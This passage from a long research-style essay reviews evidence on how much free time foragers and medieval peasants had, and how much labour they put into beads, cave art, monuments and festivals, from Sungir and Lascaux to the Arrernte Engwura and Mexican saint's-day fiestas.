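| Hadza, 16 camps | Getting and preparing food, toolmaking, eating | Men about 50, women about 40 |
| Other foragers, average | The same as for the Hadza | Men about 33, women about 28 |
| Agta, ten camps, 2014 | Work outside camp and chores | About 44 |
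| Eight small-scale societies, people with no commercial work | Nearly all tasks, including childcare and learning | Men 45–47, women about 53 |

When researchers count most household tasks as work, their totals usually fall between 40 and 55 hours a week. The average for foragers other than the Hadza is lower, but it leaves out childcare and most cleaning.

The same research compares foragers with other great apes, which spend seven or eight hours a day feeding themselves, while foragers average 4.5. Foragers use more energy getting food than apes do, because they dig, chop, climb and carry loads over long distances, but they get far more food per hour. A male chimpanzee would have to forage for over 14 hours a day to produce the surplus that a 40-year-old Hadza man does. Kraft and colleagues argue that people used the hours they saved to socialise and learn from one another around the camp,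 which made them better at getting food. If that is right, at least some free time has been productive for as long as people have been foragers, and a band without it would have had less to eat.

People seem to take less free time when extra work gains them more. In the eight societies, men who did only commercial work worked 10 to 15 hours a week more than men who did none, though there was no clear difference among women. Bhui and colleagues don't claim to know why. Markets might make work more rewarding by offering better goods, or they might change what people want. The pattern fits Kaplan's picture of foragers who rest when another hour of work would achieve little. If that picture is right, their leisure was always vulnerable to anything that made the extra hour worth more.

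### Did farming leave people with less time?

Sahlins thought that people worked harder as their technology became more complex. The evidence on early kinds of farming is mixed.

Kraft and colleagues compared 14 forager societies with 22 societies of horticulturalists, who grow crops in small gardens and often also hunt and fish. The foragers spent 4.5 hours a day on feeding themselves and the horticulturalists spent 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups varied widely, from 2.6 to 7.0 hours among the foragers and from 1.8 to 8.5 among the horticulturalists.

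But gardeners got about three times as much food for an hour's work, 2,162 kilocalories against 729. They could have matched an average forager's daily output in about an hour and a half. They kept working, and much of the extra food apparently went to feeding more children. Tsimane women, who garden as well as forage, have 9.1 children on average and use about half as much energy getting food as Hadza women, who have 6.2. This is what Malthus would have expected. Families grew without anyone having to give up leisure, but the working day stayed about as long as before.

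The Agta, a forager population in the northern Philippines, did lose leisure. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues studied 359 people in ten Agta camps in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (2019). Some camps lived entirely by foraging, while in others up to 80% of the work outside camp was non-foraging work, mostly farm labour. Comparing camps within one population avoids many of the differences in climate and custom that complicate comparisons between the Hadza and the Tsimane.

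The researchers recorded what everyone was doing four times a day, for a total of 10,706 observations. Adults spent about a third of the daylight hours at leisure, and they had less leisure in camps that did more farm work. On the fitted trend, leisure was about 15 percentage points lower in the camp with the most non-foraging work than in a camp with none. The difference was about 22 points for women, while for men it was small and could have been chance. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the study, people who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week outside camp, compared with about 20 for those who foraged. Women in the camps that farmed most had half as much leisure as women in camps that only foraged.

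The kind of farming may partly explain why farming takes time from the Agta but not from the average horticulturalist. The Agta mostly do the very labour-intensive work of planting and harvesting wet rice, on land that belongs to other people. Many of the horticulturalists clear their own plots and later let them grow back. *Oil palm and gendered time use*, a study of Indonesian farmers, describes a similar contrast. Villagers who grew food on shifting plots had spells of intense work followed by rest, while women who worked on oil palm plantations were short of time all year.

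Researchers also disagree about effort. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* (2012) reports that traditional farmers burn more energy a day than the Hadza, and concludes that the first farmers probably worked harder than foragers in exchange for a more reliable food supply. The two groups could still have worked similar hours, since an hour of hoeing can be more tiring than an hour of looking for honey. But two people with the same number of free hours may not have the same energy left for dancing.

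### Talk by day and by firelight

People spent much of their free time resting and talking. The Agta spent 72% of their leisure close to at least one other adult. Ju/'hoansi conversations are unusually well documented because Wiessner took notes on 174 of them in 1974. According to Live Science's *Campfire Tales Served as Early Human Social Media*, each lasted 20 to 30 minutes and involved at least five adults.

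Wiessner published the results in *Embers of Society* (2014). The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that 34% of daytime conversations were complaints, criticism and conflict, 16% were joking and only 6% were stories. After dark, around the fire, 81% were stories. Most were about the adventures of people the listeners knew or had heard of, and children and adults learned from them how marriage and kinship worked and what other groups were like. Wiessner later went back and recorded 68 firelight stories about hunting trips, murders, marriages, births and getting lost in the bush.

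The Ju/'hoansi were not unusual in this. Wiessner reviewed the literature on 60 forager societies and found that night was "prime time for entrance into imaginary worlds of the supernatural" (quoted in Peaceful Societies). The Crow, the Dakota, the Koyukon and many other North American groups had rules that limited storytelling to winter nights. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* suggests a practical reason, which is that telling stories in the middle of a summer's day would have taken time away from getting food. Linguists who asked for stories in summer often annoyed the people they were interviewing, who had more active things to do.

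Telling stories by firelight took little time away from work. People can't gather nuts in the dark, and almost every anthropologist whose records Bhui and colleagues used reported very little productive work outside daylight hours. The storytellers gave up some sleep and firewood. Even very strong competition for food would have put little pressure on a habit like this, so its survival is weak evidence about whether people would have kept a habit that required much more time or resources. The rules against telling stories in summer are more informative. People who made such rules had presumably noticed that stories and work can conflict, and they resolved the conflict by moving the stories to a time when they interfered less. The fable of the rats leaves out this possibility, since its rats can only make art or not make it.

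### Can recent foragers stand in for ancient ones?

All of these studies describe people who lived in the twentieth or twenty-first century, not relics of the Stone Age. In *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, Kelly (2013) argues against fitting foragers into any single type, whether affluent or downtrodden.

Several features of modern life probably gave recent foragers more free time than their ancestors had. Metal knives and axes save work, and so does trade. In the four camps with records, the Agta sold or exchanged over a quarter of the food they foraged, including half of their meat and fish. Dyble and colleagues estimate that swapping fish for rice gave the Agta about three and a half times as many calories. Food was probably also less scarce for the many forager populations that were growing.

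Other changes have the opposite effect. Foragers today often live on land that farmers and herders didn't want, and in some places game and other wild food are scarcer than they used to be. An Ice Age band on a rich coast or a plain full of reindeer may have needed less time to feed itself than the Hadza do. Nobody knows the net effect of all these changes, so an average such as 4.5 hours a day is a poor guide to life 30,000 years ago.

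The range is more useful. People in the busiest forager society in Kraft and colleagues' sample spent seven hours a day feeding themselves, about as long as chimpanzees do. If people with stone tools were typically that busy and slept eight hours, they would still have had nine hours a day for childcare, housework and everything else, some of them after dark. It seems safe to say that ancient foragers nearly everywhere had some free time. It is harder to say how much of it they could have used to get more food, and counts of modern working hours can't settle that.

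### The medieval peasant's year

Farmers are easier to study in one respect, because their employers kept accounts. The most famous claim about their free time, that medieval peasants had half the year off, comes largely from the economist Juliet Schor's book *The Overworked American*.

*Pre-industrial workers had a shorter workweek than today's*, an extract from Schor's book, says that whole peasant families in the thirteenth century worked no more than 150 days a year on their land. It gives about 120 days for some labourers in the late fourteenth century, 175 for unfree labourers and 180 for farmers who were also miners. Schor took the 150-day figure from an unpublished 1986 paper by Clark.

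In ACOUP's *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVb* (2025), Devereaux argues that Schor picked the lowest numbers and ignored their caveats. The 120 days come from Nora Kenyon's research on day labourers, but those days were probably not all the work the labourers did, and Kenyon herself concluded that the normal working year was 308 days. Clark also argued for a much higher figure, 250 to 300 days, in a 2018 article. Devereaux couldn't obtain Clark's unpublished paper, but the article doesn't present this figure as a change of mind, and he suspects that Schor misread Clark as she had misread Kenyon. Econofact's *Do current Americans work four times as many days per year* (2026) also cites Clark for a medieval working year that can't have been much below 250 days in most centuries, while Americans now average 241.

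The low figures also count only part of the work people did. A family that spends 150 days on its own fields may spend many more working for a landlord or neighbour, and a lord's accounts show only the days that tenants worked for the lord. None of the figures includes spinning, brewing or looking after children.

Schor's overall estimate is much less dramatic than the figures that became famous. She assumed that holidays, including Sundays, took up about a third of the year and that people worked 9.5 hours on the remaining days. That makes about 243 working days and 2,309 hours a year, which is 360 hours more than she gives for the average American worker in 1987.

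### Two ways to estimate working days

Historians have few direct records of how many days anyone worked. Most of what economic historians know about pay comes from the daily wages of building workers, recorded in the archives of large institutions, according to Campop (2025), a group of population historians at Cambridge. To estimate yearly income, economic historians multiply the daily wage by an assumed number of working days. Allen uses 250 and Clark uses 300.

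Robert Allen and Jacob Weisdorf (2011) turned this calculation around. They fixed what a family consumed and asked how long a man had to work to pay for it. If the family's basket costs $C$ a year and a day's work pays $w$, he needs

$$D_{\text{need}} = \frac{C}{w}$$

days. By Econofact's account, a male farm worker needed about 300 days a year before the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, and at least 150 in the late Middle Ages, when the survivors earned much more. Clark's wheat wages fit this pattern, since a man in 1400 earned as much wheat in 150 days as his descendant in 1650 did in 300.

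This is the number of days a man had to work. He may well have worked more, so Allen and Weisdorf compared it with separate estimates of the actual working year. They found two periods in which farm labourers worked longer, and attributed both to hardship, with labourers working more just to buy the same basket.

Jane Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, compared two kinds of contract. Some men worked by the day, while others served one employer for a whole year in return for money, food and lodging. If men could choose between the two, they should have expected to earn roughly the same either way. With $A$ for the full value of a year's contract, the number of days a casual labourer worked is then about

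$$D_{\text{implied}} = \frac{A}{w}.$$

If a year's contract was worth 1,200 pence, a casual labourer paid four pence a day would have to work 300 days to earn as much, while one paid eight pence would have to work only 150. Humphries and Weisdorf concluded that the usual assumptions overstate the length of the medieval working year and understate that of the industrial one.

That conclusion conflicts with Clark's 250 to 300 days, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. A yearly contract offered security, so men might have accepted less for it than they could have earned by the day, which would make $A/w$ too low. Both formulas also divide by the same daily wage. When that wage doubles after a plague, both estimates of the working year fall, so their agreement on short medieval years is weaker confirmation than it looks. And if Campop is right that many recorded "wages" were what customers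 paid for labour, with workers receiving only part of it, then $w$ is too high and both formulas give too few days.

### Chosen leisure or lack of work?

If some medieval labourers worked only 150 or 200 days a year, they might have preferred free time to more money, or they might have spent the other days looking for work. Employers' accounts don't show which, because they record only payments to the people who were hired.

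If labourers chose their free time, they should have taken more of it when wages were high, whereas unemployment should have been worst when wages were low and there were too many people for the available land. England was crowded before the Black Death, and a man needed about 300 days' pay a year to keep a family at subsistence. Any days he didn't work then were probably days when he couldn't find work, much like the days when the Ju/'hoansi could find nothing worth hunting.

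After the plague, choice becomes the better explanation. Labour was scarce and employers wanted men for the whole year, but Schor notes that many labourers refused to work except by the day. They seem to have worked until they had their customary income and then stopped. This is evidence that poor people would give up earnings for free time when they could, whatever the exact number of days they worked.

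Holy days were a third kind of free time. No individual labourer chose them, and they fell whether or not there was work to do. They are the most interesting kind for the question of value erosion, because a rule that stops everyone from working also stops anyone from getting ahead by working more. The rats had no way to arrange such a rule. It lasts only as long as someone enforces it, and governments later abolished many holy days.

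The labourers' own free days were less secure. As England's population recovered, wages fell, and a family needed more days' pay to buy the same food. The sons of men who liked their leisure had to give it up, so leisure would have declined even if those men had as many children as everyone else. By the eighteenth century, Londoners were giving up a large amount of free time. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth, cited by Bhui and colleagues, estimates that London men worked about 2,300 hours a year at the start of the Industrial Revolution and 3,300 by its end.

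## How much labour went into art, ornament and monuments?

Free time limits how much culture people can produce, but they can also spend it sleeping. Objects are better evidence of how people used their free time, because a researcher can carve a copy of a bead and time the work. Dividing those hours by the hours people had to spare gives a rough estimate of the share of their free time they spent making things that did not provide food.

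### Thirteen thousand beads

The most lavish Ice Age graves in Europe are at Sungir (or Sunghir), near the Russian city of Vladimir. One held a man aged 35 to 45 and, according to Sapiens, about 3,000 beads of mammoth ivory. Another held two boys, aged about ten and twelve, with more than 10,000 beads, some 300 pierced fox teeth and 16 ivory spears. Archaeology's *Scholars Analyze Russia’s Sunghir Burials* (2018) dates the graves to 34,000 years ago.

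Most researchers think each bead took about an hour to make, according to the website Don's Maps. Writers often credit this estimate to the archaeologist Randall White. If there were $B$ beads, each took $h$ hours, and $n$ adults each had $f$ free hours a week, then making them all would have used up the band's free time for

$$T = \frac{Bh}{nf}$$

weeks. With 13,000 beads at an hour each, and 12 adults with 20 free hours a week, $T$ is 13,000/240, or about 54 weeks.

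Only the number of beads comes from the excavation. The hour per bead is an estimate, and the other two inputs are guesses, so it helps to see how the answer changes with them:

| Change to the inputs | Weeks of the band's free time |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| Half an hour per bead | 27 |
| Two hours per bead | 108 |
| 25 adults instead of 12 | 26 |
| 10 free hours a week | 108 |
| 60 free hours a week | 18 |

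The 60 hours are roughly what adults in Bhui and colleagues' eight societies had left after work and sleep.

The formula also rests on the unstated and more doubtful assumption that the band made all the beads at once for the funerals. The anthropologist Erik Trinkaus, who co-led a study of the graves, told Live Science that the people of Sungir probably wore heavily beaded clothes all the time. *The Mortuary Behavior at Sunghir* notes that the same kinds of beads were also found where people lived. According to Stone Pages, the researcher Zhitenev found that some of the ornaments show long wear, while others, including a roughly polished horse figure, look as if they were made hurriedly for the burial. The two graves may also be up to several generations apart.

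If the band made the beads over 20 years, each adult spent about 54 hours a year on them, or about an hour a week. At that rate, beadmaking seems to have been a hobby that required little sacrifice.

Even an hour a week might matter to selection, though. The foragers in Kraft and colleagues' comparison got about 729 kilocalories per hour of work. At that rate, 13,000 hours of work would have fed one person 2,000 kilocalories a day for 13 years, which is most of what it takes to raise a child. Twelve adults in a stable population raise about 12 children to adulthood, so raising one fewer would put them at a disadvantage of about 8% per generation. With that disadvantage, bead-makers who started out as half the population would fall to one in a thousand in about 2,000 years.

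People went on making beads for far longer than that, so the real disadvantage must have been much smaller, or the beads must have brought some benefit. Like the Ju/'hoansi telling stories by firelight, the carvers probably worked at times when they could seldom have been getting food, since winter evenings are long at Vladimir's latitude of 56° north. Most bands also made fewer beads, since according to Zhitenev the boys' grave contains more ornaments than any other Eurasian burial of its period.

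But the 13,000 hours leave out a lot of work, including making the spears and finding the ivory. If the 300 fox teeth were all canines, they came from at least 75 foxes. Burying the clothes also meant no one else could wear them, so relatives who wanted beads had to carve more.

### The age and spread of cave art

The oldest reliably dated cave art is a hand stencil on Muna, an island off Sulawesi in Indonesia. Griffith University announced in January 2026 that a team including Adhi Agus Oktaviana had dated it to at least 67,800 years ago. The team used uranium-series dating, which measures the radioactive decay of uranium in the mineral crust that grew over the paint. The crust is younger than the paint, so the method gives a minimum age.

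The oldest known picture of anything more than a hand is also from Sulawesi. It shows human-like figures with a pig and is at least 51,200 years old, according to *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago*. Arab News' *Archeologists discover world’s oldest artwork in Indonesia’s Sulawesi* reports that the Muna stencil is only about 1,100 years older than Spanish stencils that some researchers attribute to Neanderthals.

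The known range of Ice Age art is still growing. Kovac (2026), in *For 100 years, scientists thought these red markings were natural*, reports that people probably made the red lines in a Welsh cave about 17,000 years ago. Ontiveros Valdes (2026), in *Cave markings discovered in Ireland could transform understanding*, describes possible Ice Age art in Ireland, which people may have reached on foot from Wales.

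The cave on Muna is the most direct evidence about selection, because people painted there repeatedly for at least 35,000 years, or about 1,400 generations. If only painters' children had learned to paint, even a 1% reproductive disadvantage would have all but ended the habit in that time. But a hand stencil takes minutes, so the disadvantage may have been thousands of times smaller than 1%. Art that took so little labour could have survived with or without any benefit, so art that took more labour is better evidence of whether art was beneficial.

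### What Lascaux required

Lascaux, in south-western France, has more than 500 painted and 1,500 engraved images and signs. Gittins and Pettitt, in *Is Palaeolithic cave art consistent with costly signalling theory?*, list what it took to make them. Beyond the first chamber the painters needed artificial light, and archaeologists have found about 130 stone lamps. One black pigment contains a rare mineral that probably came from the Pyrenees, about 250 km away, and white clay came from more than 20 km away.

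Some of the paintings are too high to reach from the floor. The painters probably stood on logs, ladders or narrow ledges, although Gittins and Pettitt think claims about scaffolding may be exaggerated. Elsewhere they had to crawl. One chamber full of engravings is barely passable and has dangerous levels of carbon dioxide near the floor. A plaited rope, of which a fragment survives, may have helped people climb down a five-metre drop.

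Gittins and Pettitt put the total at hundreds of hours of work. Even a thousand hours would be less than a tenth of what the Sungir beads took, so the most celebrated cave art in Europe may have taken less work than a few sets of beaded clothes. If making it was like making other rock art, the work wasn't physically tiring either. In an experiment that Gittins and Pettitt cite, people copying Californian rock engravings used less energy than they would have gardening or walking outdoors.

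Training probably took longer than the painting. The animals at Lascaux are anatomically detailed, and the artists drew them from memory. One red cow high on a wall looks distorted up close but natural from the floor, so its painter must have planned for viewers below. Painters at Chauvet, a much older cave in southern France, already used perspective, so these skills did not build up slowly over the whole Ice Age. Each generation therefore had to learn a difficult craft from the one before.

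No one has measured how long the Lascaux painters trained. If ten painters had each practised for 1,000 hours, their training would have added 10,000 hours, bringing the total labour for Lascaux close to that for Sungir. They may have done some of this practice in sand or on hides, leaving no trace. Some of it may also have helped them hunt, since drawing a deer from memory requires close attention to deer.

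### Monuments

Göbekli Tepe, a hilltop site in south-eastern Turkey, is the best-known monument that people built before they depended on farming. Between about 10,000 and 8000 BC they put up large oval buildings with T-shaped limestone pillars, many carved with animals. The largest standing pillars are 5.5 metres tall and weigh about ten tonnes, according to the Göbekli Tepe Research Project's *Building big*. The quarries are up to 700 metres away, over uneven ground that slopes upwards.

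Estimates of the labour vary widely. Klaus Schmidt, who led the excavations at Göbekli Tepe, thought it took hundreds of people to quarry, move and raise each large pillar. The project's researchers argue that a band of 25 to 50 foragers could not have spared enough workers, so several bands must have joined forces. They cite the Indonesian island of Nias, where 525 people took three days to drag a large stone three kilometres. But they caution against assuming that the task required that many people, because a big crowd also showed off the host's status.

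The archaeologist Banning used engineering formulas instead of comparisons and found that fewer than 20 adults could have moved all but the largest pillar. He later concluded that he had overestimated the weights by up to 20%. He also notes that early estimates of the teams needed for Easter Island's statues ranged from 180 to 700 people, but islanders using traditional methods later moved and raised statues with 16 to 18 men. Banning's calculation covers only dragging the pillars over the ground, but nobody else has published an explicit one.

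Estimates for a whole enclosure also differ widely. P2P Foundation's *Measuring Monumentality and Cooperative Labor Across Human History* gives about 300 person-years, while Skeptic reports an estimate of days to several weeks, depending on crew size. Even 500 people working for three weeks would amount to only about 29 person-years.

Even on the highest estimate, building the enclosures took a small share of people's time. Surveys suggest there were at least 20 enclosures, and at 300 person-years each, 20 would have taken 6,000 person-years. If people built them over 1,000 years, that averages six full-time workers, or 3% of the labour in a community of 200 adults. The excavators think people kept taking the enclosures apart and rebuilding them, so the true share may have been higher, but even double that share would have left 94% of their labour for other things.

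Labour estimates for earth mounds are similar. Foragers at Poverty Point in Louisiana and early farmers at Silbury Hill in southern England each raised a mound of more than 200,000 cubic metres. If one person could dig, carry and dump a cubic metre a day, 200,000 cubic metres would take about 550 person-years. A thousand adults who each worked 20 days a year, about 5% of their time, would finish in ten years. The digging rate and the number of workers are guesses, and halving either would double the building time.

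Averages like these can understate the burden. A family that spent twenty days hauling earth might lose almost nothing in a slack season, but a good part of its food during a salmon run or a harvest. A large crew also has to eat. At Göbekli Tepe, the nearly 500 cubic metres of debris in the largest enclosure include many animal bones smashed for marrow. The project's researchers interpret these as the remains of feasts for the builders. Banning thinks much of the debris is everyday household refuse, and newer excavations have found small houses and hearths at the site. If he is right, the builders lived next to their monument and could work on it whenever they had time.

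### Did crowding reduce art or encourage it?

In 1983 the archaeologist Michael Jochim argued that art helped hold crowded communities together. According to the World History Encyclopedia, he and Clive Gamble proposed that south-western France and northern Spain were a refuge during the Ice Age, where so many people lived that conflict was hard to avoid. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if competition strips art away, which is that the most crowded places would have the least art.

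Salmon were central to Jochim's argument. They return to the same stretches of river every year, so people who depended on them had reason to settle nearby and keep others away. Mellars, in *Relations culturelles et écologiques au Paléolithique supérieur*, agrees that the region was densely populated but doubts that salmon contributed much to this. Salmon bones are large and sturdy, yet excavators find very few of them, even at carefully dug sites. One reindeer provides as much meat as 10 to 20 adult salmon. A cluster of painted caves also lies near the lower Rhône, which flows into the Mediterranean and had no Atlantic salmon.

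Mellars thinks that reindeer, horses, cattle and deer could have supported the population. Mild winters and rich grazing kept the herds large, and if one species failed, people could hunt another. On this account the region was crowded because it had plenty of food. That makes it a poor test of whether art survives poverty, but better evidence that art survives when people have rivals nearby, since art evidently flourished there.

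The timing is less favourable to Jochim. French (2015), in *The demography of the Upper Palaeolithic hunter–gatherers of Southwestern France*, counted archaeological sites as a rough guide to population. Her figures add up to about 91 sites per 1,000 years between 25,500 and 24,600 years ago, compared with 6 between 29,500 and 26,100 years ago. French takes the peak as support for the idea of a refuge. But the most accurate dates for Lascaux are probably those between 22,500 and 21,500 years ago, when the count was only 18 to 33. Chauvet's paintings are far older than the peak, and Sulawesi was never a refuge from ice sheets.

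None of this evidence is decisive, because Lascaux has very few good dates and French's other measures of population, such as the density of stone tools and animal bones, disagree with one another. She also divided the number of sites in each period by its length in years, which can make a short period look more crowded than it was.

Walker, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, looked for a link between rock art and population density. They divided the globe into cells about 100 km wide and 25 years long, and used climate and genetic data to estimate how many people lived in each. The median density was 29.8 people per 100 square kilometres in the 119 cells where dated rock art first appears, and 15.3 in the others.

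They explain this without conflict or social cohesion, by treating art as something communities catch from one another, like a disease. Let $I$ be the share of communities that make rock art. Communities meet more often when population density $\rho$ is higher, and Walker and colleagues assume that meetings increase with its square root. If art spreads at rate $\beta$ per meeting and communities lose it at rate $\gamma$, then while $I$ is small,

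$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx (\beta\sqrt{\rho} - \gamma)\,I.$$

Art spreads only if the bracket is positive, which requires a density above

$$\rho^* = \left(\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

Communities forget how to make art faster than others can teach them when population density falls below a threshold, which the best estimate puts at about 12 people per 100 square kilometres. If they lost the skill half as often, the threshold would be a quarter as high.

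In this model, art can disappear without anyone outcompeting the artists. Unlike the loss on the island of the rats, this loss is reversible, because a community can relearn the skill from its neighbours. The Inughuit, an Arctic people, reportedly lost the skill of building kayaks and later relearned it from neighbours.

The evidence for the model has weaknesses. Larger populations make more paintings, so archaeologists are more likely to find one. About 60% of the dated sites are less than 10,000 years old, and large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas are almost missing from the data. In France, Spain and Portugal the difference in density nearly disappears (28.5 against 26.7 people per 100 square kilometres), so the study provides little support for Jochim's idea in the region he was writing about.

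### The end of the painted caves

European cave art eventually declined. The Magdalenian, the last great period of animal painting, ended about 15,500 years ago. In the Azilian, which followed and lasted about 4,000 years, people in south-western France largely stopped painting animals on cave walls. Their best-known art is pebbles marked with dots and stripes.

The decline of cave art looks like a candidate for value erosion, but the population seems to have shrunk. If groups without cave art had been outbreeding the painters, we would expect it to have grown. By French's count, the number of sites per 1,000 years fell from about 59 in the final Magdalenian to 27 in the Azilian, and the typical occupied area of a cave or rock shelter fell from 112 to 35 square metres. There is also no clear evidence of hunger. The density of meat-bearing animal remains was highest in the Azilian, though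 the samples are too small to rule out chance.

A loss of teachers fits better, because fewer and smaller groups would have had fewer skilled painters, and apprentices would have met them less often. The climate was also warming, and as forests replaced open grassland, the herds that people had painted became scarcer. Tastes may have changed too. These explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because people who stopped painting caves may have started carving trees.

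### What preservation hides

Wood, hides, feathers and body paint have almost all disappeared, and songs and dances left nothing. At Sungir, the clothes rotted away, leaving the beads that decorated them. At Lascaux, people and animals brushing past have rubbed images off the walls of the narrower passages.

Even paint on stone survives only in favourable places. *The effects of climate change on the Pleistocene rock art of Sulawesi* covers one district with more than 300 art sites, where surveys find new ones every year. The oldest art there exists only on rock with a hardened surface. Painters may well have used softer rock too, but it would have flaked off along with the paint. Researchers also overlook art that has survived, as they did for a century with the red lines in Wales.

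The hours in this section are therefore minimums. They cover only work that survives, and the share of free time that went into all art and ornament was larger, perhaps many times larger. This bias weakens the optimists' case, whereas scholars' tendency to study customs that lasted strengthens it. The loss of perishable work also makes apparent declines hard to interpret, because a switch from stone to wood looks like a loss of art in the surviving record. A lack of beads and paintings is therefore only weak evidence that poor people made no art, although finding them can prove that they did.

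### Shared values or the power of a few?

The amount of labour spent on a monument does not show what the labourers wanted. A P2P Foundation page gives 300 person-years for an enclosure at Göbekli Tepe and 400,000 for the Great Pyramid. If the pyramid took 20 years, it occupied an average of 20,000 people at a time. Egypt's king wanted a tomb, but it is much less clear that the people who dragged the stones would have chosen that work. A farming state could keep building even if most families would rather have had the food.

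The Sungir graves could support either view. Boys of ten and twelve had had little time to earn 10,000 beads, which suggests they were born into an important family. Burials at the site also varied widely, so not everyone received this treatment. But beads were also found around the living area, and if Trinkaus is right about everyday clothing, the whole community wore them. Grieving parents of any rank might also have buried everything they had with their child.

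Lascaux looks more communal. Gittins and Pettitt searched it for signs of individual artists showing off, a form of costly signalling, and found almost none. The painters followed the same conventions and painted the same few animals, mainly horses, although the bones near the cave come mostly from reindeer. Gittins and Pettitt conclude that the art was a message from and about the group. That may be right, but a strict leader could also have made everyone paint alike.

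Some evidence suggests that Göbekli Tepe was not open to everyone. Its imagery is entirely male, and bone awls and clay figurines, which are common in settlements of the period, are rare or missing. The excavators suggest that the enclosures may have belonged to clans, male hunters or secret societies. If so, the people who carried the stones and cooked the feasts might not have been allowed inside.

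For value erosion, it matters whether the labour was voluntary or forced. A family that carved beads for its own children could have lost ground to neighbours who didn't. But if a chief made everyone in the valley haul stones, no family could get ahead by refusing, so selection could act only between valleys, as with compulsory holy days. A monument that a few powerful people forced on everyone else might therefore survive competition more easily than one that each family was free to abandon.

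## What did poor people spend on festivals, ritual and religion?

A festival takes resources away from raising children more directly than a cave painting does. A family that feeds guests has less grain for itself, and it may spend days dancing when the fields need planting. But festivals leave little for archaeologists to measure, so the best evidence of how much food and time they took comes from eyewitnesses who kept notes.

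### Four months of ceremonies at Alice Springs

In September 1896, Arrernte people began to gather at Alice Springs, in the desert centre of Australia, for the Engwura, a series of ceremonies that completed the initiation of young men. Some travelled 200 miles. Baldwin Spencer, a professor of biology in Melbourne, and Francis Gillen, who ran the local telegraph station, were present. They wrote in *The Native Tribes of Central Australia* (1899) that the Engwura lasted until the middle of January, with at least one ceremony every day and five or six on some days.

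For the first few weeks, men, women and children danced together in the evenings. The men then moved to a separate ceremonial ground, where they lived for nearly three months, according to Spencer and Gillen's earlier report, *An Account of the Engwurra or Fire Ceremony*. There they acted out the deeds of ancestors, each of whom belonged to a particular place and a particular animal or plant.

Most of the work went into preparation. One performer wore a headdress of twigs and human-hair string that weighed at least thirty pounds. His helpers spent two hours building it on his head for a performance of a few minutes. Another ceremony about frogs took five hours to prepare. The men took the decorations apart after each performance, even if the next one needed an object that looked the same, because each object could stand for only one thing.

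More than a hundred adults took part. If each of them spent three hours a day on the ceremonies for 120 days, the total was 36,000 hours, nearly three times the estimate for the Sungir beads. Three hours is a conservative guess, since the men sometimes sang until two or three in the morning.

To feed everyone, the hosts collected stores of seed before the visitors arrived, and the younger men hunted. Custom required the hunters to give most of the meat to the older men, who stayed in camp. For two weeks or more near the end of the gathering, the initiates left at sunrise to hunt all day and were not supposed to eat their catch. Spencer and Gillen doubted that all of them obeyed, but also noted that the young men had already gone three or four weeks without much to eat.

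Flour supplemented the wild food. In a letter of February 1897, reprinted in *Gillen's Scientific Correspondence* (Morphy, Mulvaney and Petch 1995), Gillen told Spencer that the Arrernte would never again see flour "so liberally dealt out", and admitted that he had been afraid throughout that the gathering would break up. The South Australian Museum's *Francis James Gillen* credits him with facilitating the event at his telegraph station. Gibson (2013), in *Addressing the arrernte*, examined a speech that Gillen gave as the Engwura opened and found signs that Arrernte people had agreed to the research and helped to shape it, so they were not simply performing for rations.

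So the Engwura of 1896 doesn't show that desert foragers could support a four-month festival by foraging alone. An earlier one may have been shorter or smaller, but earlier foragers had more land to hunt on. NFSA's *Gillen & Spencer*, a page from Australia's national film and sound archive, quotes Spencer's later remark that contact with white settlers generally restricted Aboriginal people's food supply. Gillen's flour may have replaced food the Arrernte had lost.

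Young men gave much of the meat to old men. Gillen called knowledge of the ceremonies "a never-ending source of profit to the old men", who expected a gift of food before they would show one. During the Engwura, a young man whose dead father had belonged to the frog totem brought in a euro, a kind of kangaroo, and the old men then put on a frog ceremony for him. Such gifts don't reduce the amount of food in the camp, although they may affect whose children get it. The time and energy that went into headdresses, however, couldn't be used for anything else.

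The Arrernte told Spencer and Gillen that the Engwura made men braver, wiser, kinder and less likely to quarrel. The older men also used the gathering to settle tribal business and pass on the tribe's unwritten history. A man could not easily stay at home, because people believed that anyone who ignored the summons would come to serious harm. As with the compulsory holy days of medieval Europe, few people could have got ahead of others by not taking part.

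### Holy days, church-ales and patron saints

Farmers in medieval Europe spread their festivals over the year. Schor's estimate of the working year implies about 70 holidays besides Sundays. Clark estimates a longer working year, which leaves between 13 and 63 days for holidays, and people must have been ill or unable to find work on some of those days.

It is hard to say how much of this spending was a sacrifice. At an English church-ale, parishioners brewed ale, sold it to one another and put the profit towards the church, so the money they spent was partly payment for a drink and partly a tax. Members of religious guilds paid dues that went towards candles, prayers for dead members and a yearly feast.

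Spanish conquerors brought the Catholic calendar to Mexico and gave each town a patron saint, with a festival on the saint's day. Montero and Yang (2022), in *Religious Festivals and Economic Development*, collect historians' and anthropologists' findings on what the festivals cost. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, local governments in the Valley of Mexico spent three-quarters of their revenue on festivals. A festival usually lasted at least three days, with processions, masses, music, dancing, fireworks, bull runs and a feast.

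In the 1790s the colonial government capped this spending, which it called "superfluous and vicious". Villages responded by moving the cost to households. Each year, 10–15% of households took a turn as *mayordomos*, who organised the festival and paid for it. Custom fixed what they had to spend. The amount hardly changed after a bad harvest, and some families sold land to pay it.

The anthropologist James Greenberg worked out a full budget for Santiago Yaitepec, a village in Oaxaca, in 1973. That year 28 men served as mayordomos and spent 127,872 pesos between them, about 4,566 each (roughly $2,200 in 2020 dollars). The total includes goods and labour they supplied themselves.

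| What the money went on | Share | Pesos per sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Food other than meat | 38% | 1,735 |
| Building a new church | 23% | 1,051 |
| Mezcal | 20% | 913 |
| Meat | 14% | 639 |
| Fireworks, incense, cigarettes and the like | 5% | 228 |

Greenberg calculated that the food would have fed the whole village for 13.5 days. If that figure includes meat as well as other food, which together made up 52% of the budget, the full budget was worth about 26 days of food, or 7% of what the village ate in a year.

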